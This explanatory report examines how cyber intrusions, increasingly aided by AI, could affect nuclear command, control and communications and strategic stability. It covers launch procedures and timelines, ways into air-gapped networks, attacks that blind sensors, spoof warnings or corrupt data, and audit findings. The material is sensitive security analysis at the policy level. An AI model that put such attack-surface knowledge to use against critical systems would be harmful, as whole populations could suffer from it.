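# AI, cyber vulnerabilities of nuclear command and control, and strategic stability

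## How nuclear command systems work and what stability means

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that warn a government of attack, support its leader's decision and carry nuclear orders to the forces. All nine nuclear-armed states have such a system. Much of NC3 depends on computer networks, which have flaws that an intruder can use. President Ronald Reagan reportedly questioned his advisers about this danger in the 1980s after watching the film *WarGames*, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026). AI systems that find and exploit software flaws have made the concern more urgent.

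An intruder could do harm without firing a missile. A government that suspects an intruder is in its networks may stop trusting its own warnings, or doubt that it could still retaliate an hour later. Either doubt could push it towards using nuclear weapons early.

The United States has published more about its nuclear command system than other nuclear powers have about theirs, so most of what follows starts there. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the system comprises as many as 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. It also gives an official estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernizing them from 2025 through 2034. Modernization alone accounts for $79 billion in the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025). The figure of 250 leaves out the many ordinary military networks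 and sensors that feed into the nuclear systems or could connect to them, which Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He also distinguishes command and control, the president's exercise of authority, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the means of exercising it.

### One warning, from detection to launch

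*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) uses public documents and interviews with former officials to reconstruct what would happen if Russia fired a large salvo of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States.

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines almost immediately after launch. Ground stations process the signal and send it to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which the United States runs jointly with Canada; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Duty teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders how confident they are that the signal shows a real attack.

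Besides satellites, early warning uses large radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, which detect missiles in mid-flight, track them and estimate where they will land. The American assessment process draws on both because, under a rule called dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles should confirm an attack warning. A fault or unusual natural event that causes a false warning from a satellite's heat sensor is unlikely to cause one from a radar at the same time.

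The rule has a limit that matters for computer security. Hays recounts that a training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 each produced false warnings of a Soviet attack. Both faults arose in the equipment behind the sensors, and independent sensors help against such an error only if officers go back and compare the original data. The president also does not have to wait for the radars, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before they could provide further evidence.

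As the warning becomes more certain, officers convene an emergency conference over secure lines and bring in more senior people step by step until they reach the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would skip most of these steps. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would give advice if anyone could reach them in time, but the president need not take it. In a companion paper on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service explains that the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

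When discussion turns to nuclear strikes, the duty officer at the Pentagon center opens a formal decision conference. A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a briefcase that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can choose one of them, ask Strategic Command to draw up another if time allows, or wait. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves to the officers on the line that they are talking to the president, but it does not fire the weapons, contrary to popular accounts.

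The Pentagon center then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted string reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. It goes out by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio.

What happens at the other end depends on the weapon:

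- In the missile fields, each squadron of 50 ICBMs has five crews of two officers. A crew compares the codes in the message with a sealed card from its safe, enters the plan and turns its keys together, which counts as one vote. Two votes launch the missiles, so six of the ten officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead.
- Submarines stay submerged, because surfacing would give away their position. They listen for very-low-frequency signals, which penetrate seawater. Launching reportedly takes four people, among them the captain, who must fetch a key from a safe.
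- Bomber crews can take off on warning and wait for orders in the air. Bombers are the only one of the three that a president can call back.

Two kinds of aircraft back up the fixed command posts. The E-4B is a flying command center for the president and the defense secretary. The E-6B relays orders to submarines and can launch the ICBMs remotely if the underground launch centers no longer can.

### How many minutes

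Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service give these timings, all of them approximate:

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Satellites detect a launch | Almost immediately |
| Radars detect ICBMs in flight | About 10 minutes after launch |
| President considers and decides | Under 10 minutes |
| Command center sends the order | About 1 minute |
| Silo missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after the order arrives |
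| Submarine missiles are ready | About 15 minutes after the order |
| Warheads arrive from Russia | About 30 minutes after launch |
| Warheads arrive from submarines near the coast | About 15 minutes after launch |

On these figures, a president who wanted to launch the silo missiles before Russian ICBMs landed would have to give the order by about minute 27. The radar warning would arrive around minute 10, leaving about 17 minutes, much of which would go to assessment, conferences and briefings. If the missiles came from a nearby submarine, the president would have to give the order by about minute 12. Reagan complained in a memoir of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

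Leaders are under pressure to decide quickly because an attacker can hit missile silos, bombers still on their bases and the command system itself. They can wait to use submarines at sea. Many nuclear decisions would not be this urgent. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) distinguish decision windows of a few minutes from windows of hours or days. The longer windows could follow, for instance, an enemy's use of a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. Shanahan allows for decision windows of weeks.

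Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive. Some American writers call this "launch under attack", but Hays reserves that phrase for a launch after the first warheads have exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever forces survive. The US government deliberately does not disclose which it would do.

Critics of the prompt option argue that it makes a launch on a false alarm more likely, and that a president without it would have to wait for better information. Its defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. They add that having both options strengthens deterrence. Chambers and colleagues favor keeping it, but they single out one source of time pressure in the worst case, the risk that the president will lose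 contact with the forces. If waiting might mean losing the ability to respond, the option to wait has little value. The time a president has to decide therefore depends partly on how much the president trusts the command network to survive, and an intrusion could reduce that trust without damaging any missiles.

### Always and never

Governments expect a nuclear command system to ensure that weapons always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. The American military calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

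Some measures help both to ensure that weapons can be used when ordered and to prevent their unauthorized use. Better message authentication, for example, helps crews act on a real order and reject a forged one. Many other measures advance one goal but hinder the other. Most American nuclear weapons have electronic locks, called permissive action links, which open only with a code from higher command. These locks make it much harder for a rogue officer or a thief to detonate a warhead. But a crew with a working weapon and a real order cannot use it if the code does not arrive. Hays observes that the locks deliberately slow the process to allow human oversight.

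The voting rule in the missile fields is a similar compromise. A launch requires votes from two of the five crews, so one crew cannot start a war alone, but a launch can still go ahead if three crews refuse or have been killed in an attack. Requiring all five votes would make both unauthorized and authorized launches harder.

Predelegation, which gives subordinate commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under set conditions, moves furthest towards "always". An enemy who kills the leader or cuts communications then gains much less, because someone else can give the order. But more people can also start a nuclear war, based on whatever information they have locally. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states whose lower-level commanders can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis run a higher risk of unintended escalation, even when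 neither side has crossed a declared red line.

The United States has something close to predelegation. If the command posts on the ground stop working, a senior officer aboard the airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures, so outsiders can't tell how much discretion the officer has. In Britain, each prime minister instead leaves sealed instructions, the letters of last resort, for the captains of the missile submarines to open if they lose all contact with the government.

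This trade-off shapes how a state can respond to cyber threats. Officials who mainly fear that intruders will forge an order will add checks, but those who mainly fear that intruders will cut communications will be tempted to remove checks or delegate authority to lower-level commanders. If a state fears both, no single arrangement addresses both threats.

### How other nuclear powers differ

Of the other nuclear powers' systems, Russia's most closely resembles the American one. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe each as a vast Cold War network of ground, space and airborne parts under a single decision-maker. A Hudson Institute paper on decision time adds that both countries keep forces they could launch before an incoming attack landed. Each country's warning system therefore monitors continuously for an attack by the other, and a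 warning from either system could prompt a launch within half an hour.

China has been moving in the same direction, though how far is in dispute. The Pentagon says China has an "early warning counterstrike" posture, which amounts to launch on warning. Erickson (2025), summarizing the Pentagon's report of December 2025, lists detection of an ICBM in 90 seconds, an alert in three to four minutes and missiles in more than 100 silos. China's government has said publicly only that it is improving early warning, command and control and rapid response, which the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* treats as falling short of confirmation.

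A missile in a silo can be launched on warning only if it has a warhead on it, and it is unclear how many of China's do. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) considers it unlikely that China's leaders hand warheads to the military in normal times, given Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the missile force. But its analysts cannot reproduce the Pentagon's warhead count without assigning warheads to a significant number of the new silos. If their judgment about normal times is right, the new posture would work only after China had raised its alert level, and false alarms in peacetime would be less dangerous.

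It is also uncertain whether China follows dual phenomenology. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* gives two reasons for doubt: Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensors, and Chinese optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. Fusion can make the data clearer, but a second sensor is a check only if someone can still read it separately. The same analysis considers automated retaliation unlikely.

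India and Pakistan assign nuclear decisions to collective bodies. In India, a political council led by the prime minister decides, supported by an executive council. Pakistan has a National Command Authority, also led by the prime minister, but a military body called the Strategic Plans Division runs nuclear matters in practice. Both countries concentrate their command posts near the political capital and have less infrastructure overall. Saltini and colleagues note the concern that this creates single points of failure. A smaller network gives an intruder fewer ways in, but it leaves fewer alternatives when one part stops working. Leaders would also have much less time to respond, because a warhead launched from a neighboring country would arrive well within the half hour it takes to travel between Russia and the United States.

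### Stability and the routes to nuclear use

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or is pushed towards nuclear use in a crisis. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, argues that stable deterrence depends on a successful first strike being impossible. Arceneaux defines stability as the ability of states to get through crises without escalating to nuclear weapons. Two states could meet Winnefeld's condition but not Arceneaux's. Even if neither could win by striking first, one might still use nuclear weapons because it misread what the other was doing.

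Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, makes a first strike hopeless. It requires weapons that can survive, which people usually associate with hidden submarines and hardened silos. It also requires that a leader or successor survive and learn what has happened, and that the order get through. A submarine that never receives the order can't contribute to retaliation unless its captain already has instructions. Counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities, can aim at any of these requirements.

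Stability depends as much on what states believe about command networks as on the hardware itself. A state that wrongly believes its own network is compromised will feel use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to fire nuclear weapons early for fear that they will soon be destroyed or cut off. A state may also take risks it would otherwise avoid if it wrongly believes it could disable an opponent's network.

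Governments that feel vulnerable may respond in ways that make matters worse. The *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies lists launch on warning, predelegation and lower thresholds for nuclear use among the likely responses to new threats against nuclear forces. Launch on warning and predelegation both make retaliation more certain, which should discourage an attacker. But launch on warning leaves less time to catch a mistake, and predelegation lets more people make one.

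Nuclear weapons could come into use by three routes, and a weakness in the command network bears on each of them differently.

Deliberate use is a leader's considered choice to use nuclear weapons, whether to strike first, to retaliate, or to stave off defeat in a conventional war. The concern here is that a government might think it could escape retaliation by blinding or silencing its opponent's command system. If a president decided to use nuclear weapons when no attack was under way, officers at the command center would have time to ask questions and call in advisers.

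Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that neither side set out to cause and that grows out of conventional fighting or misreading. It includes a launch that a leader orders because of a false warning. The order is genuine and the system carries it out as designed, but the leader's belief is wrong. Many writers instead call a war that starts from a false alarm accidental.

Accidental use, in the narrower sense, happens without a valid order, through a malfunction, a forged message that a crew accepts, or an officer acting alone. The locks, codes and two-person rules exist to prevent it. Knight-Boyle judges the chance of an American launch without a presidential order to be extremely low. But these safeguards cannot prevent an inadvertent launch, which rests on a miscalculation, because no lock or code can check whether the president is right. Inadvertent use therefore deserves the most attention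 in any discussion of intrusions.

Cyber espionage is entering a network to copy information without disturbing how it works, while a cyberattack uses access to disrupt, corrupt or destroy data or equipment. The two can have opposite effects on nuclear stability. The *Introduction* counts espionage among the things that may help stability, since a government that can read its rival's networks may better understand what the rival intends. An attack on the same networks could cut nuclear forces off from their leaders or corrupt the information that reaches them. Both require the intruder to get in and stay unnoticed at first, so a defender who discovers an intrusion at that stage has to guess whether its purpose is espionage or attack.

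## What an intruder could do, and how hard it would be

An intruder has to reach a critical part of a nuclear command network and make it fail to mislead the network's users or cut them off. Analysts largely agree on how this could happen, but they disagree about how many governments could do it and how much damage it would take to make nuclear war more likely.

### Ways in, and what an air gap stops

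Nuclear forces use electronics and software from many suppliers, and someone could tamper with a part before the military receives it. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a Nuclear Threat Initiative study and one of the more alarmed assessments, notes that many key weapon components are made in secure plants. It warns against assuming that parts of the command network are as well protected.

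Maintenance equipment offers another way in. A computer with no outside connection still needs repairs, new programs and fresh data, and whatever brings them in can also bring in malware. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) gives the example of the machines that shape nuclear weapon components, which staff must be able to program even though the machines have no direct internet link. Insiders can also bring in malware, on purpose or through carelessness. The same essay rates the rogue insider as the hardest threat to the weapons laboratories' programs and databases to guard against.

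An intruder could also attack the links between sites. Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compares them in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. Radio signals can be intercepted, but an attacker has to be within range and usually has to break encryption to alter them. Satellite ground stations often stay in one place, which makes their links easier targets than those of a moving aircraft. Attacking a cable requires physical access, so cables are safest on a country's own territory and less safe under the sea.

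An air gap separates a network from the internet and other outside networks. It keeps out attackers whose only way in is an internet connection. It also hampers an intruder who does get in, because malware on an isolated network cannot easily send back what it finds or receive new instructions. But an attacker can still cross the gap physically, through a corrupted component, infected maintenance equipment or a disloyal employee. The United States and Israel used this kind of access for Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which had little or no connection to the outside world.

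Air gaps are also often less complete than their owners believe. According to *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, security specialists have learned to distrust claims that an organization's business and critical networks are entirely separate. Where hidden connections exist, malware meant for a conventional military system could accidentally spread to a nuclear one (Acton 2020). Even a truly isolated network may draw its electricity from the public grid, so an attacker might disrupt it without entering it.

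### Five effects

To blind an early-warning system, an intruder would have to disable either so many satellites and radars that officers could not tell whether missiles were coming, or the centers that process the data. The sensors differ in design, so an intruder would need a separate way into each type. There are fewer processing centers. Schneider thinks the most capable states could shut one down for a while, for instance by cutting its power, but that generators or manual substitutes should limit the damage. Such an outage would help only a government ready to fire its missiles while it lasted. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a state would be more likely to hide a real attack this way than to fake one.

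To create a false warning of a missile attack, an intruder would have to get around the main safeguard, dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to detect the attack. The intruder would have to forge both a satellite signal and a matching radar track, or plant false data in the computers that process the sensor data, as happened by accident with a training tape in 1979. The officers on duty would then have to accept the warning without checking it.

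Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say this could "absolutely" happen, because an intruder could cause deliberately what accidents have already caused. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, is more doubtful about what would follow. He notes that nuclear command systems have produced hundreds, perhaps thousands, of false alarms, none of which has led to a launch.

A state has little reason to fake its own missile attack on a rival, which may be why Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer expect a third party or a non-state group to be behind a faked attack. But Lindsay doubts that non-state groups have much ability to get into a nuclear command network.

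An intruder could also aim more broadly to corrupt the information that leaders see. Even when the warning sensors work perfectly, reports about a country's own forces, the enemy's movements or the state of the network may be wrong. To cause such errors, an intruder has to alter the databases or software that combine many reports into one picture. Authentication, audits and comparison between sources help to catch bad data, but small, consistent errors are harder to spot than large ones.

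*A cyber SIOP?* (Long, 2017), whose title refers to the American nuclear war plan of the Cold War, gives an example from conventional war. A military that loses satellite navigation will switch to other methods. But if someone has slightly altered the navigation data, it will keep firing weapons that miss by perhaps a dozen meters, and at first it will not understand why. Analysts generally consider this kind of deception feasible for a capable state that can reach the data.

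To block a launch order completely, an intruder would have to disable every route between the leader and the forces. The United States sends the order over several routes at once, and aircraft can take over from the command posts on the ground. A local or temporary block is much easier. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call it plausible, citing a hardware fault that cut crews off from 50 missiles in 2010.

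An intruder could also sabotage the weapons, so that the order arrives but the missile or aircraft doesn't work, or cut the lines that rival governments use to talk to each other. Cutting those lines wouldn't stop any orders, but in one of the study's scenarios, Russian commanders doubt a warning of American missiles and can't reach their American counterparts to ask about it.

An unauthorized launch would require more safeguards to fail at once than the other attacks would. A forged order would have to carry the right codes, and the crews would have to accept it and turn their keys. Without a forged order, the intruder would have to bypass both the crews and the electronic locks. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call a forged order less credible than their other scenarios, though they think the risk may grow. They worry more about an intruder who disables a base's security systems and helps someone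 steal a weapon, which the thief would still have to unlock. Lindsay adds that anyone plotting a launch would need a reason to want a nuclear war and a way to evade counterintelligence.

### Schneider on the shape of the network

Scholars who start from nuclear strategy mostly expect cyber operations to make nuclear use more likely, but those who have studied real operations, wargames and survey experiments find little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. Schneider argues that both groups have overlooked the structure of the network under attack.

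A network consists of nodes, such as sensors or command posts, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub. A network with many small nodes and several paths between them can lose a great many nodes at random and still carry messages, but one that relies on a few hubs with few paths between them will break down after far fewer losses. Governments still have good reasons to choose hubs, because hubs are efficient and easy to control, and a government wants tight control over who can send a nuclear order.

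Schneider combines this contrast with a second one. A nuclear network can be separate from conventional forces, or it can be entangled with them, which means that the two share sensors, links, bases or weapons. She makes a prediction for each of the four combinations:

- Few large hubs, separate from conventional forces: the highest chance of deliberate nuclear use. An attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect the damage to be wide and lasting, so striking first looks more attractive.
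- Few large hubs, entangled: the highest chance of inadvertent use. An enemy may attack a hub to win a conventional battle and cripple nuclear command without meaning to.
- Many small nodes, entangled: the highest chance of accidental use. No single node is such a valuable target, but the network is so complicated that an attack may have effects nobody foresaw.
- Many small nodes, separate: the most resistant to attack, but also the least efficient and the most expensive.

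She then applies the scheme to the parts of a nuclear force. For most of the nuclear age, missile warning depended on a few satellites that did little else. Modern states collect data from many more sensors, so disabling one matters less, and software can discard a reading that disagrees with the rest. But the data now flows into a few processing centers that also serve conventional forces. This gives attackers reason to target the centers whether they want to blind an opponent before a nuclear strike or only to win a conventional war.

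Schneider notes in a footnote that her optimism about sensors does not hold where only one or a few sensors can see a particular launch site. This exception could matter a good deal for missile warning, because the large American warning radars stand at only five locations. Intelligence in general comes from a much larger set of satellites, aircraft and ground stations.

After the Cold War the United States and Russia kept fewer weapons, and as aircraft and other launch platforms grew more expensive, governments had more reason to give each one both nuclear and conventional tasks. An intruder would still need a different method for each type of platform. Schneider thinks an attacker would be most tempted to strike first if it had tampered with a component used in many different weapons, such as a semiconductor, because it could then hope to escape retaliation. Such tampering would take years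 of work in the supply chain. She is more concerned about a bomber or submarine on high alert whose electronics start to fail in a crisis, leaving its crew to decide whether the errors mean an attack has begun.

Command posts are the most fragile part of nuclear command and control because they are few, have few links, and their orders flow in one direction. States accept this fragility because the arrangement keeps rogue officers from launching weapons. Schneider judges that command posts are the hardest targets to get into and the least likely to be compromised, but that a successful attack on them would create the greatest incentive for deliberate nuclear use.

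### Why false data may be worse than a blackout

Taking likelihood into account, Schneider ranks attacks on trust in data as the most dangerous. When an attacker shuts down a facility, its staff know it is down and can turn to a backup. The attacker must also keep it down or strike in the short time before it recovers. An attacker who alters data does not need a large or lasting effect, because operators who find a few false entries may stop trusting all the other data in the system, even when it is accurate.

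Extra capacity helps less against manipulated data than against equipment failure. A spare communications link can replace a broken one, but if two links carry contradictory reports, somebody has to decide which to believe. That decision gets harder as the software that sorts the data becomes more complex, because its operators understand less about how it reached a result. Schneider expects the problem to be worst at the processing hubs, where one manipulation can affect the whole picture of the situation.

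Fear of intrusion may also change how a state handles its weapons before anything fails. If leaders doubt their network, they may put forces on alert and give commanders authority to fire, which could make a minor fault much more dangerous. Schneider calls the likely result accidental use, although in some of these cases a misled leader would give a real order.

Her four predictions come from network theory, and she does not test them against a set of cases. Nobody has publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system that could serve as a test. She notes that people have so far reacted very cautiously to nuclear false alarms, which counts against the idea that bad data would quickly lead to a launch.

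### The case from technical difficulty

Skeptics about these dangers argue that even if nuclear networks have flaws, an attacker has to find the right one in a secret system, exploit it unnoticed, and be confident that the attack will work at a chosen moment.

Preparation alone is a large task. To aim a nuclear missile at a bunker, planners mainly need to know the bunker's location and strength. To attack its computers, according to Long, they have to identify the system and its weaknesses, write code to exploit them and find a way to deliver it. To attack a missile, they would ideally examine a sample, but no country is likely to obtain a rival's intercontinental missile. The best substitute may be a related part. Russia's mobile missiles, for instance, ride on launch vehicles derived from a more widely sold design. Lindsay adds that the attacker must also learn how the people in the system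 behave, because they may find ways to work around a failure. Stuxnet, which targeted a uranium plant, took years to prepare, and Lindsay expects the command system of a working nuclear force to be a harder target.

Nuclear systems are also custom-built, so a method that works against one may not work against another. The same nuclear warhead can destroy many kinds of target, but Long notes that a method for attacking an air-defense missile's communications may be useless against a ballistic missile. Attackers therefore have to choose their targets long in advance and cannot improvise in a crisis. In 2011 American planners reportedly considered cyber operations against Libya's air defenses, and against Pakistan's for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. They rejected the idea partly because of the time needed to prepare.

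The design of the older American network helps the defender. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* reports that many senior military leaders regarded the cyber threat to it as "fairly minimal", and attributes this to hardwired point-to-point connections that are largely separate from other military and civilian networks. According to the essay, the threat will probably grow as modernization replaces these connections.

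Some links carry information in only one direction. A submerged submarine, for example, can receive an order without answering. An intruder who got something harmful across such a link would hear nothing back, but Lindsay says a sensitive operation needs progress reports and a channel for updates. Schneider counts one-way links among the reasons command posts are fragile, since they leave fewer ways around a break.

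Redundancy creates more work for an attacker. If orders can travel by satellite, radio and cable, an intruder has to defeat all three, and if the three are designed differently, a single flaw cannot disable them all. Lindsay recommends both redundancy and variety as defenses but warns that they are expensive and make the whole system harder to run.

Even an attacker who got past all this could not fully test the method as engineers test a missile on a range, because switching off a rival's command network would give the method away. A rehearsal on a copy of the network would be reliable only if the copy were accurate, and the real network will change in wartime as parts of it are damaged and the enemy turns to reserve procedures. A leader who relied on such a method to launch a first strike would be risking the country on something that had never worked against the real network in wartime.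 Lindsay says that a surprise attack in peacetime, based on confidence in a cyber operation, "strains credibility".

The alarmed and skeptical camps both cite a 2013 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated and well-funded opponent. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer build their warning on that finding. Long points out that the board was describing opponents able to spend years and billions of dollars, and that it also found affordable defenses that would stop most others. The same network can favor offense by an engineer's standard, because a determined attacker can eventually get in, and favor defense by a political scientist's, because the attacker must spend billions to overcome protection that cost millions.

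The cost therefore limits the number of possible attackers, but the states that matter most could still afford it. The board named the United States, China and Russia as countries with the necessary resources. Lindsay expects nuclear powers to carry out most intrusions into nuclear command networks, because an attacker would want its own deterrent to fall back on if the operation failed. More attackers could join the list if AI makes the work cheaper. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists new ways of disrupting command and control among the possible uses of AI, along with stronger supply-chain attacks.

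### Smaller effects that could still frighten a leader

The technical argument is strongest against a clean disarming strike, in which one state disables another's nuclear forces and escapes retaliation, because nearly everything would have to work. It is much weaker against effects that merely make a government doubt its network, since even a failed operation may cause alarm.

Long warns that an attempt to get into a rival's national command system could be extremely provocative if the rival detected it, even if the intruder never used the access. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that a credible but false claim to have planted malware in nuclear weapons could undermine confidence in those weapons as much as real malware would. The person making the claim would not need to solve any of the problems that the skeptics describe.

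An ordinary breakdown could have the same effect. Long observes that radar operators usually know when an enemy is jamming them, but that a good cyberattack may look just like a technical fault. In a crisis, operators may therefore mistake a fault for a cyberattack. The fear that a larger attack would follow has some precedent. In a 1984 Soviet exercise, the imagined American attack began with electronic warfare and strikes on command centers, followed by a devastating attack on Soviet nuclear forces.

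The lack of testing also leaves an attacker unsure that a hidden method will work and a defender unable to prove that no such method exists. Even if engineers search a network and find no malware, a nervous leader may worry that they missed something. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes Russia as already acutely worried about interference with its nuclear systems, and China as particularly exposed because its arsenal is limited.

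A short outage can still be useful to an attacker. Long thinks policymakers would be unlikely to rely on cyber operations alone against nuclear forces, and would expect only temporary effects from them. But if mobile missiles could not move or fire for a few hours, a conventional or nuclear strike against them might be much more likely to succeed. A government that discovered such a plan would have reason to fear even a brief loss of contact.

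Fear alone does not explain a launch, however. Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, and most of them depend on error, confusion or panic. A leader who learns that the command network is failing also has a reason to settle, because a war would probably go badly. Lindsay considers all 21 very unlikely, but he thinks nuclear war would be so destructive that even a small added risk deserves attention.

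A frightened government might well take precautions before it considered a launch. In the wargames behind *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, vulnerability encouraged players to predelegate or automate nuclear command and control, although overconfidence in cyberattacks was the greater danger. The amount of fear that would lead to a launch probably varies between states. Lindsay thinks the most dangerous combination is a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defenses facing a strong cyber power, as when North Korea faces the United States. Schneider thinks it might take little to make North Korea use nuclear weapons first, and North Korea's 2022 nuclear law threatens first use if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

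## What audits, tests and failures have shown

Over four decades, auditors, advisers and test teams, nearly all of them American, have looked for weaknesses in military computers and published some of their findings. Much of their evidence comes from ordinary weapons and networks, so it applies only indirectly to nuclear command.

### The review after *WarGames*

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David the weekend it came out, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. He described the plot at a White House meeting (on June 8, 1983, according to MEL Magazine) and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers.

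According to Kaplan (2016), a journalist's history of cyberwar, Vessey came back a week later and said the problem was "much worse than you think". Several agencies then produced memos and studies. Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

Reagan had asked about sensitive computers in general, and the directive was equally broad. Vessey's answer therefore doesn't establish that an outsider could have reached the nuclear forces in 1983, although the film's plot can make it sound like a finding about nuclear command.

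### What nobody had tested by 2013

Thirty years later, the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) made a much more specific statement about nuclear systems. Both the alarmed and the skeptical camps cite it. The study's 24 members worked for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings from the military, the intelligence agencies, companies and laboratories.

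One classification sorts attackers into six tiers by skill and money. Attackers in the bottom two tiers mostly use known flaws, and those in the middle two can discover new ones. The top two tiers are states that can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems.

The board's most striking evidence came from red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. Small Pentagon red teams, working for a short time with tools anyone could download, regularly disrupted military exercises. Organizers typically had to restart the disrupted exercises without the intrusion to get any use out of them. The board also cited a real case from 2008, when an infected flash drive led to a significant compromise of the Pentagon's classified networks.

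Neither the red teams' successes nor the flash drive involved an attack on nuclear command. The Defense Science Board found that the military regularly evaluated nuclear forces for reliability and readiness, but that nobody had assessed most of the systems "end-to-end" against an attacker from the top two tiers. An end-to-end assessment covers the whole chain instead of checking each part separately. A 2007 Air Force study had covered some of this for the ICBMs, but the board did not consider it complete.

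So the board had found a gap in testing, not a way to break in. It recommended that Strategic Command be responsible for keeping nuclear communications and delivery systems available under the most capable kind of attack. The military had traditionally called a nuclear force "survivable" if it could withstand a massive nuclear strike and then retaliate. The board wanted the definition to also require that the force could withstand a top-tier cyberattack.

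Later readers have sometimes overstated what the study found. In their foreword to the report by Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, Ernest Moniz, Sam Nunn and Des Browne quote the board's warning that commanders could lose trust in their information and in their control of forces, and conclude that the world's most lethal weapons "are vulnerable". The board gave that warning while describing a full-scale war in which guns fail to fire and food and fuel do not arrive. Nuclear systems probably share some of the weaknesses of the department that bought them, but the study did not demonstrate a specific one.

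Two outside experts criticized the study's advice to keep nuclear retaliation available as a last resort against a catastrophic cyberattack. The Arms Control Association's *Study Sees Cyber Risk for U.S. Arsenal* quotes James Lewis, a cybersecurity specialist, who doubted that cyberattacks could do enough damage to justify such a threat. Barry Blechman of the Stimson Center said that the advice went against decades of policy that had narrowed the role of nuclear weapons. Neither objection concerns the study's finding about missing assessments.

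### General Kehler's reply

On March 12, 2013, soon after the study became public, senators asked General Robert Kehler about it. Kehler headed Strategic Command, which was responsible for the nuclear forces. According to the Arms Control Association, he said he was confident that nuclear command and the weapons platforms did not have a "significant vulnerability", meaning one that would stop his command from doing its job or cut the president off from the forces. He cited continuing reviews and the network's many hardwired links.

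That is a high threshold. A flaw that delayed a message, corrupted a database or cut off contact with one squadron of missiles could fall below it and still alarm a leader in a crisis.

Kehler also qualified the assurance, adding, "We don't know what we don't know" (Washington Free Beacon, *Securing Command*). He called a full review of the nuclear systems "homework" for his command. He wanted a more comprehensive, recurring evaluation of the threat, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Needs Better Evaluation Of Potential Cyber Attacks On Nuclear Systems*.

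General Kehler's and the board's statements can both be true. Kehler said that the reviews so far had found nothing that would disable the force, while the board said that those reviews had not assessed the whole system against the best attackers.

Kehler was more definite about electrical power. Senator Jack Reed asked whether an attacker could disable missile silos and bomber bases by taking down the local power grid. Kehler replied that designers had built the force to work through the most extreme circumstances they could imagine, and that he was not concerned about losing grid power (transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2014*, 2013). General Keith Alexander, the head of Cyber Command, agreed about the nuclear forces but expected much more trouble for conventional commands such as the one that moves troops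 and supplies, whose communications would suffer badly.

### The board's second study

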